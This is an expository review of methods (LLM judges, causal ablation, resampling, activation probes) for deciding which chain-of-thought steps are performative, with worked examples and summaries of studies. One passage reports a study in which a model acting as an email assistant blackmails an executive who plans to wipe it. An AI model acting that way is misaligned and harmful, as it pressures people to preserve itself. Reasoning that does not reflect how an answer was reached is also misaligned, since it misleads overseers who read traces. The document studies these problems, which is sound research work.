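# Do LLM judges, causal ablation and activation probes agree on which reasoning steps are performative?

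## What is a performative reasoning step, and what would agreement between methods show?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their working before they answer a question. This text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers have trained recent models to write long traces by rewarding traces that end in a correct answer. A step is a segment of the trace, usually a sentence or a paragraph, and a trace for a competition mathematics problem can have hundreds of steps.

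Developers use these traces to find where a solution went wrong or to reward good steps during training, and safety researchers search them for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Often a second language model does the reading. These uses all assume that the written steps are related to how the model reached its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) describes how this assumption could fail. A model could write down an intermediate result, then produce its answer by an internal route that doesn't use it.

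A reader may have no way of noticing that a step is performative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives two steps from one solution to a geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again, and in the second, which comes later, that the error may lie in the coordinates of point A. Both look like ordinary self-checks. The researchers had the model finish the solution many times, with and without each step in the text so far, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The first step made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%.

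A performative step is, loosely, one that reads as reasoning but does not contribute to reaching the answer. This definition is incomplete because it does not specify what counts as contributing.

### Three meanings, one multiplication

Take an invented trace from a model that has to multiply 17 by 24:

1. We need to work out 17 × 24.
2. 17 × 20 = 340.
3. 17 × 4 = 68.
4. 340 + 68 = 408.
5. Wait, let me check. 10 × 24 = 240 and 7 × 24 = 168, and 240 + 168 = 408.
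6. The answer is 408.

In one sense, a step is performative if its text adds nothing that a reader can see. Step 1 repeats the question and step 6 repeats step 4, so both are candidates. This sense is the natural one for an LLM judge, a second language model that labels steps using written instructions (a rubric), because the judge has only the text.

Under another definition, a step is performative if it has no effect on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such steps "decorative", meaning that they appear useful but have little causal influence on the model's final answer. Causal tests, which remove or alter a step and check whether the answer changes, fit this definition.

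In the remaining sense, a step is performative if the model had already settled on its answer when it wrote the step. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the final answer could be read from a model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) before the reasoning began. Readouts of this kind are called activation probes, and they provide the evidence that a model settled on its answer early.

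The three meanings do not all classify step 5 of the trace the same way. The step is useful to a reader because it splits 17 where the earlier steps split 24, and reaching 408 by a second route is a reason to trust the first. But deleting it would very probably not change the model's answer, because step 4 has already supplied 408.

If someone alters step 5 so that the last sum comes out as 398, the model might well answer 398, or it might go back and reconcile the two totals. If the answer changes, step 5 has an effect even though a probe might have found the model settled on 408 from step 4 onwards, because the model can still revise a settled answer.

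Or suppose the model met 17 × 24 so often in training that 408 can be read from its activations before step 1. Then all six steps come after the answer is already present, including three lines of arithmetic that a teacher would mark as the solution. This timing doesn't show whether those lines have any effect. Conversely, a sentence that repeats a long word problem tells a reader nothing new, but it may determine which quantity the model goes on to calculate.

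Du and colleagues measure a step's effect on the answer by its advantage, the change in the probability of reaching a given answer when the step is added to the text before it. They point out that when the advantage is low, the step may contain nothing useful, or the answer may already be so well determined that no single step could change it. The second explanation may apply to step 3, if the model can work out 17 × 4 without writing it down.

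Zhao and colleagues deal with this by separating necessity from sufficiency. Step 5 is not necessary when steps 2 to 4 are intact. But if we corrupt the numbers in steps 2 to 4 so that they lead to 398, and leave the check unchanged, step 5 may be enough by itself to bring the model back to 408. In their examples of real self-checks, the model ignored one correct check and gave the wrong answer, but followed another and recovered. A deletion experiment on the clean trace could have given both checks the same score.

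### How the word entered the literature

The term "performative" entered this discussion through the title of *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), a paper that does not label individual steps. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on records of A\*, a standard search algorithm, solving mazes. The number of operations A\* needs measures a maze's difficulty exactly, so they could compare difficulty with the length of the model's trace. Length matched difficulty only loosely, and the match was best on mazes like those in the training data. On 100 grids with no obstacles, the model often wrote extremely long traces and found a valid path in only 5. This is good evidence, within a toy setting, against using length as a measure of thinking effort, but it does not show which parts of a trace contribute to the answer.

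Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, credit that paper for the term and define reasoning as performative when a model becomes strongly confident in its final answer and goes on generating text without revealing that confidence. The last condition is an addition to the timing meaning. They measure performativity as a gap, informally defined as how much better a probe predicts the model's final answer at a given point than a second language model does from the text so far. In place of the probe, they also use forced answering, which means cutting the trace short and making the model answer at once. The gap was much wider on easy recall questions than on hard scientific ones.

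Their discussion goes further and describes the later text as generated "without materially contributing to the decision". This is the causal meaning of "performative", and a probe alone cannot support it, because reading an answer from activations removes nothing from the trace. Forced answering gives stronger evidence, because if the model gives the same answer with the rest of the trace cut off, it did not need the missing text for that answer. But this tests the missing text as a block, and the result may not hold for each step inside it.

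Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more careful about this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They label individual steps "confabulated" if they continue after the model's apparent commitment has largely stabilized. They say the label describes a pattern in time, and they make no strong claim about whether the steps do computational work. This caveat is easy to overlook because "confabulated" is a loaded word.

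"Performative" has a similar problem, because it suggests an audience and perhaps a wish to mislead it. Goodfire's companion article *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al.) says it is not accusing models of deception, only describing a mismatch between what the text shows and what the activations seem to contain.

### What agreement is worth

No one has an independent record of which steps contributed, so the three methods can only be checked against one another. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called what such a test is meant to measure a construct, a postulated attribute that is assumed to affect test performance. They argued that when no available measure fully defines the attribute, researchers have to establish construct validity, which means using many kinds of evidence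 to show that their interpretation of the scores is sound.

They imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain test figure are "compulsively rigid", and who uses a psychiatrist's rating as the standard. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously a better sample of rigidity than counting dots, and calling one of the two "the criterion" hides the question of which is better.

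Grading the judge and the probe against the causal test is fair if "performative" means having no effect on the answer, but it is the wrong standard for someone who wants to know when the model's answer became fixed, however rigorous the experiment.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, supplied terms for comparing measures when none of them is the standard. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible, with a continuum between the two. Running one judge twice over the same trace tests reliability. Giving the same rubric to a different judge model makes the methods slightly less similar. A judge and a probe differ much more, so agreement between them is convergent validity.

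Two tests can both use the causal meaning and still disagree about which steps matter and how many do. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran two causal tests on the same invented lookup problems. Both tests substitute a different intermediate result at a stated step and record whether the final answer changes to match. One test edits the text, and the other swaps in activations from a run in which the model stated the different result. For the model Qwen3-4B, the answer switched in 88.2% of cases under text editing and 76.9% under the activation swap. In the item-by-item comparison, 111 items switched only under the edit and 14 only under the swap. These are small models on an artificial task, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

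Convergence is also not enough without discriminant validity, which is the degree to which a measure differs from measures of other things. In Campbell and Fiske's classic example, the subtests of a "social intelligence" test correlated no better with one another than with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so the scores gave no evidence of a separate ability. For reasoning steps, the obvious alternative explanations are position and length. If a model settles on its answer halfway through a trace and stays there, a probe will mark every later step as performative. A judge that merely tended to flag late steps would largely agree with that probe, and so would a rule that flags the second half of every trace without reading it. If the rule agrees with the probe as well as the judge does, the judge's agreement is weak evidence that either method measures performative reasoning.

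High agreement between two methods helps confirm their results only if they had a real chance to disagree. Two methods that each flag 90% of steps at random, independently of one another, will agree on about 82% of all steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement can also be high because a researcher has adjusted one method to fit the other, for instance by tuning a probe's confidence threshold until its labels resemble the judge's.

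They must also not share a source of error. Campbell and Fiske reprint an old study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the ratings of courtesy and a word-association measure of courtesy correlated at 0.13. The high correlation came mostly from the rating method, presumably because children who liked a classmate rated everything about that classmate highly. Two LLM judges could share a similar bias, such as labeling every "Wait" as performative or every "Wait" as genuine reasoning.

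Methods of different kinds can also share errors. Zhao and colleagues score their causal test by cutting the trace short and prompting the model for a final result, which is close to the forced answering that Boppana and colleagues compare with their probe. If such a prompt pushes a model into an early guess, both studies' results will reflect that guess. Studies also divide traces into steps differently. Du and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues split traces at blank lines, while Li and colleagues also split at sentence boundaries and transition markers, so labels from different studies may not refer to the same units. Campbell and Fiske regard independence as a matter of degree and ask for as much diversity in data sources as the subject allows. By that standard, a judge that works from text, an experiment on answers and a probe of activations are a promising combination, provided that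 researchers apply them to the same steps.

If the three methods then disagree, Campbell and Fiske offer three readings. Both of the methods being compared may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. Cronbach and Meehl warn that the disagreement alone will not show which reading is right. The multiplication example gives some reason to take the last one seriously from the start, since a judge, a causal test and a probe could each label step 5 correctly under a different meaning of "performative" and still contradict one another. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the problem with the word "aggressiveness". If one psychologist uses it to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not.

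## How does an LLM judge decide that a step is performative?

An LLM judge reads a question, some or all of a reasoning trace and a rubric, then returns labels. The rubric determines what the judge counts as performative, so it has the most obvious influence on the result. But the researcher also chooses how to split the trace into steps, how much of it the judge reads, which labels are available and how to convert the judge's labels into a percentage. Any of these choices can change the reported share of performative steps, even when the traces are the same.

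### Splitting the trace

*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, lists several ways to divide a trace into steps. Researchers can split it at every sentence or paragraph, have the model write special markers between steps, or use a language model to split it afterwards. Splitting at paragraphs seems to be the most common method, but there is no agreed definition of a reasoning step.

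Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that a blank line can fall in the middle of a derivation or a piece of code. A language model could divide the text by meaning instead, but they warn that its boundaries change from one run to the next and that it may alter the text as it copies it. They settled for splitting at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

Some evidence suggests that how traces are split into steps matters little for other kinds of label. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort steps by function. When they split 100 traces into sentences instead of paragraphs, they got about 1.63 times as many units, but their main findings stayed broadly the same. Li and colleagues compared their automatic boundaries with human ones on 350 traces and found that fewer than 4% of their probe-based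 step labels would change.

A judge looking for performative steps may be more sensitive to how the trace is split into steps, because filler and real work often share a paragraph. For example, step 5 of the 17 × 24 trace opens with "Wait, let me check," followed by three calculations. If the trace were split by sentence, those words would be a step with no content, and a judge would have good reason to flag it.

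### Two rubrics for one check

A rubric based on what the text adds might read:

> Label a step PERFORMATIVE if everything it states already appears in the question or in an earlier step. Otherwise label it CONTRIBUTES. A new calculation, fact, plan or correction counts as new, even if no later step uses it.

A rubric based on the step's effect might read:

> Label a step PERFORMATIVE if the model would have reached the same final answer without it. Otherwise label it CONTRIBUTES. Look for later steps that depend on its result, and for changes in the direction of the solution.

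The judge follows its instructions correctly under both rubrics. It labels step 5 as contributing under the information rubric because neither 240 nor 168 appears earlier in the trace, and as performative under the conclusion rubric because step 4 has already reached 408 and step 6 only repeats it.

Small changes in wording could alter these verdicts. Without the sentence about new calculations, a judge could reasonably argue that step 5's real claim is that the product is 408, which step 4 already stated.

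A deeper problem with the conclusion rubric is that the judge cannot observe what the model would have written without the step, so it has to guess from how the steps in the text connect. The verdict also depends on how the check turned out. If step 4 had given 398, the same arithmetic in step 5 would have exposed the mistake and counted as a contribution. Chen and colleagues apply a similar standard to the double-checks that models write after reaching an answer. They call these largely superficial because the checks rarely lead to substantive revisions. That fairly describes what the checks achieve, but it is less clearly a reason to call them performative, since people also check sums that usually turn out to be right.

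Over the whole trace, the information rubric flags steps 1 and 6, or 33% of the steps. The conclusion rubric flags steps 1, 5 and 6, or 50%.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found gaps of this kind in an experiment on a related question. Twelve open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's suggestion. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and used three classifiers to check whether each trace acknowledged the hint. The simplest searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, a pipeline, ran the same search, then passed traces without a match to a panel of three language models. The third was a single LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

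The word search classified 74.4% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, the pipeline 82.6% and the Sonnet judge 69.7%. These rates measure acknowledgment of the hint, not performative reasoning. A trace can acknowledge a hint and still contain many idle steps, and each trace received only one label. The study is relevant here because of the reasons the classifiers disagreed.

In a typical case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The word search counts the mention of the hint as an acknowledgement, while the Sonnet judge classifies the analysis as independent and the mention as incidental. For hints like this one, the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% under the pipeline and 53.9% under the judge. The pipeline counted 883 traces as acknowledging the hint that the Sonnet judge did not, and the reverse happened for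 2 traces. The ranking of the twelve models also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Young concludes that the classifiers measure different things, namely mention of the hint and dependence on it. The split of 883 to 2 supports this, because random errors would fall on both sides. But the classifiers also used different models, and the panel received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so the wording of the criterion may not explain the whole gap. Without human labels, we can't tell which classifier was closer to a careful reader's judgment.

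Judging dependence from text can also misidentify what caused an answer. In every case Young selected, the model had switched to a wrong answer that the hint suggested, so the hint very probably influenced the model. The Sonnet judge was therefore probably mistaken when it took the chemistry as evidence that the model had reached B by its own reasoning. A judge using the conclusion rubric could make the same mistake with any trace that presents its steps as a derivation.

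Changing the judge model may matter more than rewording the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested judges on 200 solutions to difficult mathematics problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Their score combines the share of faulty steps a judge finds with the share of sound steps it doesn't flag. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with a short prompt and 83.9 with a much more elaborate one. With the elaborate prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5.

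Such differences also affect the total count. Opus 4.6 found 62.5% of the faulty steps, and 81.7% of the steps it flagged were faulty, so it flagged only about three-quarters as many steps as the human annotators did. Errors in reasoning are probably easier to define than performative steps, so there is little reason to expect judges to differ less on performativity.

Rewriting a rubric so that LLM judges agree more with one another may not make them agree more with human experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this by having a language model rewrite the clauses over which five judges disagreed most. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance. If several judges agreed after such a rewrite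 that step 5 is performative, this might show only that the rubric now has one clear reading.

### What the judge gets to read

Wang and colleagues give their judges the whole trace and the final solution. When Boppana and colleagues want to know how early a reader could tell which answer a model will choose, they give their judge only the prefix, the part of the trace written so far.

Whether a judge sees the full trace matters because of hindsight. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites signs of a similar effect in language models. Suppose the multiplication trace had opened with a false start: "17 × 25 = 425, so take away... no, splitting 24 is simpler." A judge with the full trace can see that no later step uses 425, and may call the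 attempt idle. A judge that stops reading there sees a promising shortcut, since 425 − 17 is 408. On a hard problem, a failed attempt may also have helped by ruling out an approach. Labeling it performative would wrongly imply that the model never really tried that approach.

Showing the judge only the prefix avoids this but makes the conclusion rubric nearly unusable. At step 2, for example, the prefix doesn't show whether the solution will use 340. The information rubric works well with a prefix because it refers only to earlier text. A researcher who switches rubrics may therefore also need to change the judge's input, and comparing the two results would then mix the effects of both changes.

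Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested three judges on partial and full solutions, although the judges were looking for logical errors rather than performative steps. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with an illogical version. In the first test, the judges read up to the altered step and said whether it followed. In the second, they read the whole solution and had to find the altered step. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best judge in the first test (94.7%) and the worst in the second (55.8%). o4-mini scored 92.0% and 68.0%.

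The judges also raised false alarms on unaltered text, for 10% to 30% of single steps and 40% to 55% of whole solutions. The median solution had 13 steps, and a false alarm on any one of them counted as a false alarm for the whole solution. A judge that wrongly flagged each step 10% of the time, independently, would raise at least one alarm in about 75% of such solutions, so the higher rate for whole solutions doesn't show that reading the full text made the judges more suspicious. The two tests also asked different questions, so they show that a judge's performance depends on the set-up but don't measure the effect of hindsight.

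In another experiment relevant to the conclusion rubric, Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution and had the judges rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. The average ratings stayed around 3, compared with about 2.2 from a model that could see what was missing. The judges apparently treated coherent text as complete. A judge that barely notices missing steps may also be poor at telling which of the remaining steps the solution needs.

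The researcher must also decide whether to tell the judge the correct answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias, in which a judge ignores errors in the steps and considers only whether the result is right. Knowing the answer could similarly bias how a judge labels performative steps. A judge told that 408 is correct might label a check performative because it only confirms that answer. If the trace had ended in a wrong answer, the same judge might label every check performative because none of them caught the mistake.

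*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) guards against this by not telling the judge whether the answer was correct or which model wrote the trace. This helps, but any capable judge can still work out 17 × 24 itself. Boppana and colleagues therefore tell their judge not to solve the question and to rely only on the reasoning text so far.

### Which labels the judge can choose

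Under the same prompt, the judge can answer "N/A" if the text does not yet favor any option, and it is told that caution is better than guessing too early. This is sensible because the judge might otherwise work out the answer itself. But Boppana and colleagues measure performativity as the gap between what a probe can predict and what this judge can. Unless the scoring excludes "N/A" replies, a more cautious judge will do worse early in the trace, making the reasoning look more performative.

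Other studies force a choice, as in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, where the judges had to put every sentence into exactly one category of behavior. They disagreed most over whether admitting an error counted as a correction or a change of strategy. Forcing a choice gives doubtful cases like these firm labels, so the final percentages don't show the doubt.

The doubtful cases could easily change the measured share of performative steps. For example, a judge might label 20 of 100 steps as performative and 50 as contributing, and find insufficient evidence for the other 30. The performative share is then 20% of all steps, or 29% of the steps with a definite label. If the judge had to give every step a definite label, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

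A judge can also label whole traces, which requires fewer labels but doesn't measure how many steps are performative. A 60-step trace whose last 50 steps are performative counts once, the same as a six-step trace where only the last step is. Li and colleagues give this as one reason why their judges, which assigned one label per trace, did not match their step-by-step analysis.

Step-level labels carry more information, but they are harder for judges to get right. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 664 rubric items. The judge and annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a response satisfied the item. When both named a relevant step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. Such errors matter in a study that compares labels step by step with a causal test or a probe, even if the total share of steps labelled performative is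 about right.

### From labels to a percentage

When several judges label the same step, a study needs a rule for combining their verdicts. If three judges each flagged a random 30% of steps as performative, independently, all three would flag about 3% of the steps, at least two would flag 22%, and at least one would flag 66%. Real judges' flags overlap much more than this, so the range would be narrower, but the choice of rule would still affect how many steps count as performative.

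Some rules raise the total by design. In Young's pipeline, the panel saw only the traces that the word search had missed, so it could only add acknowledgements, and the pipeline's rate could not fall below the word search's 74.4%. When the judges in Wang and colleagues' system debate a trace, a fault that one judge raises can stand without majority support if no other judge contests it. This suits their purpose, because single judges tended to miss faults. A conservative estimate of performative reasoning would need a stricter rule.

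When traces differ in length, the overall share of performative steps depends on whether it is averaged per trace or calculated across all steps. If 3 of 6 steps are performative in one trace and 48 of 60 in another, the average share per trace is 65%, but 77% of all the steps are performative. Both figures are correct, but the second depends much more on the long trace.

Steps also differ in length. The information and conclusion rubrics disagree only about step 5 of the multiplication trace, but that step contains 21 of the trace's 48 words, counting each number and symbol as a word. Measured by words, 25% of the trace is performative under the information rubric and 69% under the conclusion rubric, so estimates of how much text the model could have saved would differ greatly.

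### Why researchers still use judges

LLM judges are practical because they need only the text of a trace, so a researcher can study any model whose traces are available, even without access to its weights. They are also cheap. Young paid $48.99 for the Sonnet judge to label all 10,276 traces, or about half a cent each. By contrast, Du and colleagues needed 50 completions per step for their advantage estimates, and left out their thinking model's longest traces because of the compute required.

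Judges can also agree very closely when the criterion is visible in the text. For *Thinking Inertia* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted about 570,000 outputs into five categories, chiefly to check whether a model had written explicit reasoning after being told not to. They chose the same category for 96.9% of all outputs and 95.5% of non-empty ones. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, but the result suggests that judges could apply the information rubric reliably. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion rubric, because a step's effect is not visible in the text, and Du and colleagues found that judges predicted it only partly.

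Finally, a judge can identify a step's purpose. Chen and colleagues used one to assign about 268,000 steps to 17 categories, including planning, forming a hypothesis and monitoring for errors. Its labels matched those of experts well overall, but less well for the rarer categories. The labels let them build on the finding that double-checks rarely change anything. When they prompted a model to reflect more fully in 62 cases where its self-correction had failed, it corrected 43. Deleting the original checks could have shown that they had no effect, but a person or model still had to read the text to recognize them as checks.

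## How do causal tests decide that a step does no work?

Under the conclusion rubric, a judge has to guess what the model would have answered without a step. In a causal test, researchers instead change the trace, or the activations behind it, have the model answer, and compare that answer with the one from the unchanged run. If the answer stays the same, or its probability changes by less than a threshold, they conclude that the step did no work.

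Researchers can remove a step in several ways, which address different questions. They can stop the trace before the step, delete the step, replace it with other text, have the model write a new continuation from that point, or keep the text and overwrite the activations.

### Truncation

Truncation, or forced answering, tests whether the model can already give its answer partway through its reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to 20 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted hard mathematics problems. They stopped the model at each sentence, prompted it for a final answer, and repeated this 100 times. If the spread of answers was the same before and after a sentence, it had no effect under this test.

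This underrates early steps. A model that has to answer right after step 2 of the 17 × 24 trace has only the intermediate result, 340. If it can't do the rest internally, it will guess, and step 2 will seem to have contributed nothing, even though step 4 later uses its result. Bogdan and colleagues note more generally that if a solution depends on a sentence that always comes late, forced answers will be poor at every point before it, whatever the earlier sentences achieved.

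One of their traces shows this. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its early reasoning points to 20, counting four digits for each 6, but at sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, which leads to the correct answer, 19. When the researchers let the model continue from each sentence, its accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answering did not detect this change, presumably because the model still had to do the whole conversion.

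### Deletion and replacement

Deletion tests whether the model still reaches its answer when one step is missing. The result depends heavily on what happens to the text after the gap. If we delete step 3 (17 × 4 = 68) and keep the rest, step 4 still reads "340 + 68 = 408", so the answer will hardly change. If we also delete the later steps and ask for an answer immediately, the test has the same weakness as truncation. If we let the model continue reasoning from the gap, it may write step 3 again.

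Bogdan and colleagues also tried a form of deletion inside the network. They left a sentence in the text but blocked all later tokens (the word fragments a model processes) from attending to it, then measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This isolates one sentence's direct effect on another. The results correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only about 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because the measurements are noisy and the two methods capture different kinds of effect. The correlation is still too weak for one method to replace the other, and they acknowledge that blocking attention creates conditions that don't occur when the model runs normally.

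Replacing a step with unrelated text keeps the trace at about its original length, so it can show whether the step's content matters or whether any text in that position would do. But an out-of-place sentence also disturbs the trace, and the model may ignore it or try to repair it.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this difficulty by inserting sentences rather than swapping them. In its main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In some traces, the model blackmails him. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from the same model in other contexts. For comparison, the researchers also had the model generate its own sentences at the same point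 and kept those with the intended meaning.

The foreign sentences changed the blackmail rate little, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The immediate reactions differed less, with the model's plan shifting after 62% to 65% of the foreign sentences and 67% of its own. So the model usually responded to a foreign sentence, but the response often didn't affect its decision. If an answer stays the same after unrelated text is inserted, the model may therefore have recovered from the insertion, so the unchanged answer is weak evidence about the original step.

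Researchers can also corrupt a step, for instance by changing its numbers, to test whether the model uses the values written there. This can make a step look more important than deletion does. The model would very probably answer 408 without step 5, so deletion would suggest that the step does nothing. But if step 5 were changed to end in 398, the model might answer 398, which would suggest that the step can decide the answer.

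### Resampling

In a resampling test, researchers have the model finish the solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. Each completed continuation is called a rollout. Because the rest of the solution is not fixed, the test can attribute much later results to an early step.

Bogdan and colleagues compare the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let Sᵢ be the original sentence at position i, Tᵢ the sentence the model writes there when it starts afresh, A the answers from rollouts that keep Sᵢ, and A′ the answers from rollouts that start before it. Then:

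resampling importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′) ‖ p(A) ]

The new sentence will often say the same thing as the old one, and such rollouts reveal little about what happens without it. The researchers therefore keep only the rollouts in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ, written Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ:

counterfactual importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

They use an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare, to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for the dataset, about 0.8. This cut-off is a convenient choice, and another would select different rollouts.

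Advantage, the measure that Du and colleagues use, follows the probability of a single answer instead. In the notation of reinforcement learning, from which they take it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question plus the trace so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that a continuation from s ends in the chosen answer, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after step a is added. The chosen answer is usually the one the original trace gave, but it can also be the correct one. A negative advantage means the step made that answer less likely.

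The two kinds of measure can disagree about the same rollouts. Suppose that before a step, 50% of continuations end in 408, 40% in 398 and 10% in 418, and after it the shares are 50%, 10% and 40%. The step's advantage for 408 is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.42, because the step changed which wrong answer the model tends to give. Du and colleagues criticize KL for this. Their objection is fair if the aim is to explain the answer the model gave, but someone studying the model's mistakes might want to know about such a step.

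### Estimating an advantage

For the check that found a sign error in the geometry solution, V is 0.52 and Q is 0.94, so the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

Each probability is estimated from only 50 rollouts, so it contains sampling error. When both probabilities are near 0.5, the standard error of their difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10. For the geometry step it is about 0.08, so a difference of 0.42 is far too large to be chance. But Du and colleagues want to find every consequential step, which they define as one whose advantage exceeds 0.1 in either direction, and a true advantage of 0.1 is only about the size of the standard error. They calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 from a single pair of estimates would take about 392 rollouts per point, or almost 120,000 for a trace of 300 steps.

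They use changepoint detection to avoid running more rollouts at each step. The method assumes that the probability of the answer stays level for stretches of the trace and jumps at a few steps. It estimates where the jumps are and pools the rollouts in each level stretch into one estimate. With 25 steps, or 1,250 rollouts, on each side of a jump, the standard error of the jump's size falls to about 0.02. A step counts as consequential if the jump exceeds 0.1 with at least 95% probability and the method can attribute it to that step alone.

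The resulting labels are stable. When the researchers split the rollouts in half, 97% to 99% of the steps that met the criterion in one half also met it in the other. With a separate significance test at each step, the figure was 10% to 36%.

The assumption of level stretches can also cause errors. In simulations where the probability climbed steadily over five steps, the method attributed a jump to a single step 81% of the time. The researchers found signs of such climbs in 4% to 13% of real series when they tracked the model's original answer. They also discard about a quarter of the jumps that are large enough to count, because they can't tie those jumps to one step. The method is therefore better at showing that a step mattered than at showing that it didn't.

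### Why a necessary step can have zero advantage

Advantage compares a step with what the model would have written in its place, which is often the same step. A competent model that has computed 17 × 20 = 340 will nearly always compute 17 × 4 = 68 next. If we remove step 3 and let the model continue, it writes step 3 again and reaches 408. V and Q are therefore both close to 1 and the advantage is close to zero, even though the written solution uses the 68 to reach 408.

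Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. Each sub-result is necessary, since a different one could have produced a wrong answer, but the model gets the expression right from any point in the trace. They argue that zero advantage is correct here because we learn nothing new from the step about where the model will end up. The measure identifies the moments when a solution could have gone another way, so zero advantage alone can't show that a step is performative.

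A different comparison would bring out the step's role. In an appendix, the researchers define leave-one-out advantage, which compares a step only with the *other* steps the model might have written. They prove that it equals

A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes this step. If the model writes step 3 with probability 0.95 and the step's advantage is 0.03, its leave-one-out advantage is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. A nearly invisible step becomes one of the most important in the trace.

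The same division magnifies errors, in this case twentyfold, and the measure is undefined if the model always writes the step. Du and colleagues did not test the measure because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same. Counterfactual importance is also hard to estimate when the model nearly always writes the step. If the model repeats the step in 95 of 100 rollouts, only five remain for the comparison, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

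### Redundancy

A trace can reach the same answer by two routes, as the 17 × 24 trace does in steps 2 to 4 and again in step 5. Deleting one step at a time could lead a researcher to dismiss both routes, even though the model needs at least one of them if it can't multiply the numbers internally.

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) of Zhao and colleagues puts their distinction between necessity and sufficiency into numbers. They test each step twice, once after the original preceding steps and once after preceding steps whose numbers they have slightly altered. Both times they compare the original step with a copy whose numbers they have altered too. They then cut the trace off and read the probability the model gives to y\*, the answer it reached with its full trace:

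necessity = P(y\* | original context, original step) − P(y\* | original context, altered step)

sufficiency = P(y\* | altered context, original step) − P(y\* | altered context, altered step)

TTS = ½ ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| )

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives 408 a probability of 0.99 when the whole trace is intact and 0.95 when only step 5, the check, is altered. Necessity is then 0.04. Suppose also that when the earlier steps are altered, the probability is 0.60 with the original check and 0.10 with the altered one. Sufficiency is then 0.50, and the score is 0.27. Judged by necessity alone, the check seems to have almost no effect, but its full score is well above 0.005, the threshold at or below which Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative.

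Because the formula takes absolute values, a step that misleads the model scores as highly as one that helps it. This suits their purpose of finding out whether the model uses a step at all. But they also treat dropping a step as equivalent to the necessity term, which they define by comparing the step with an altered copy. As step 5 shows, removing a check can have a very different effect from making it false.

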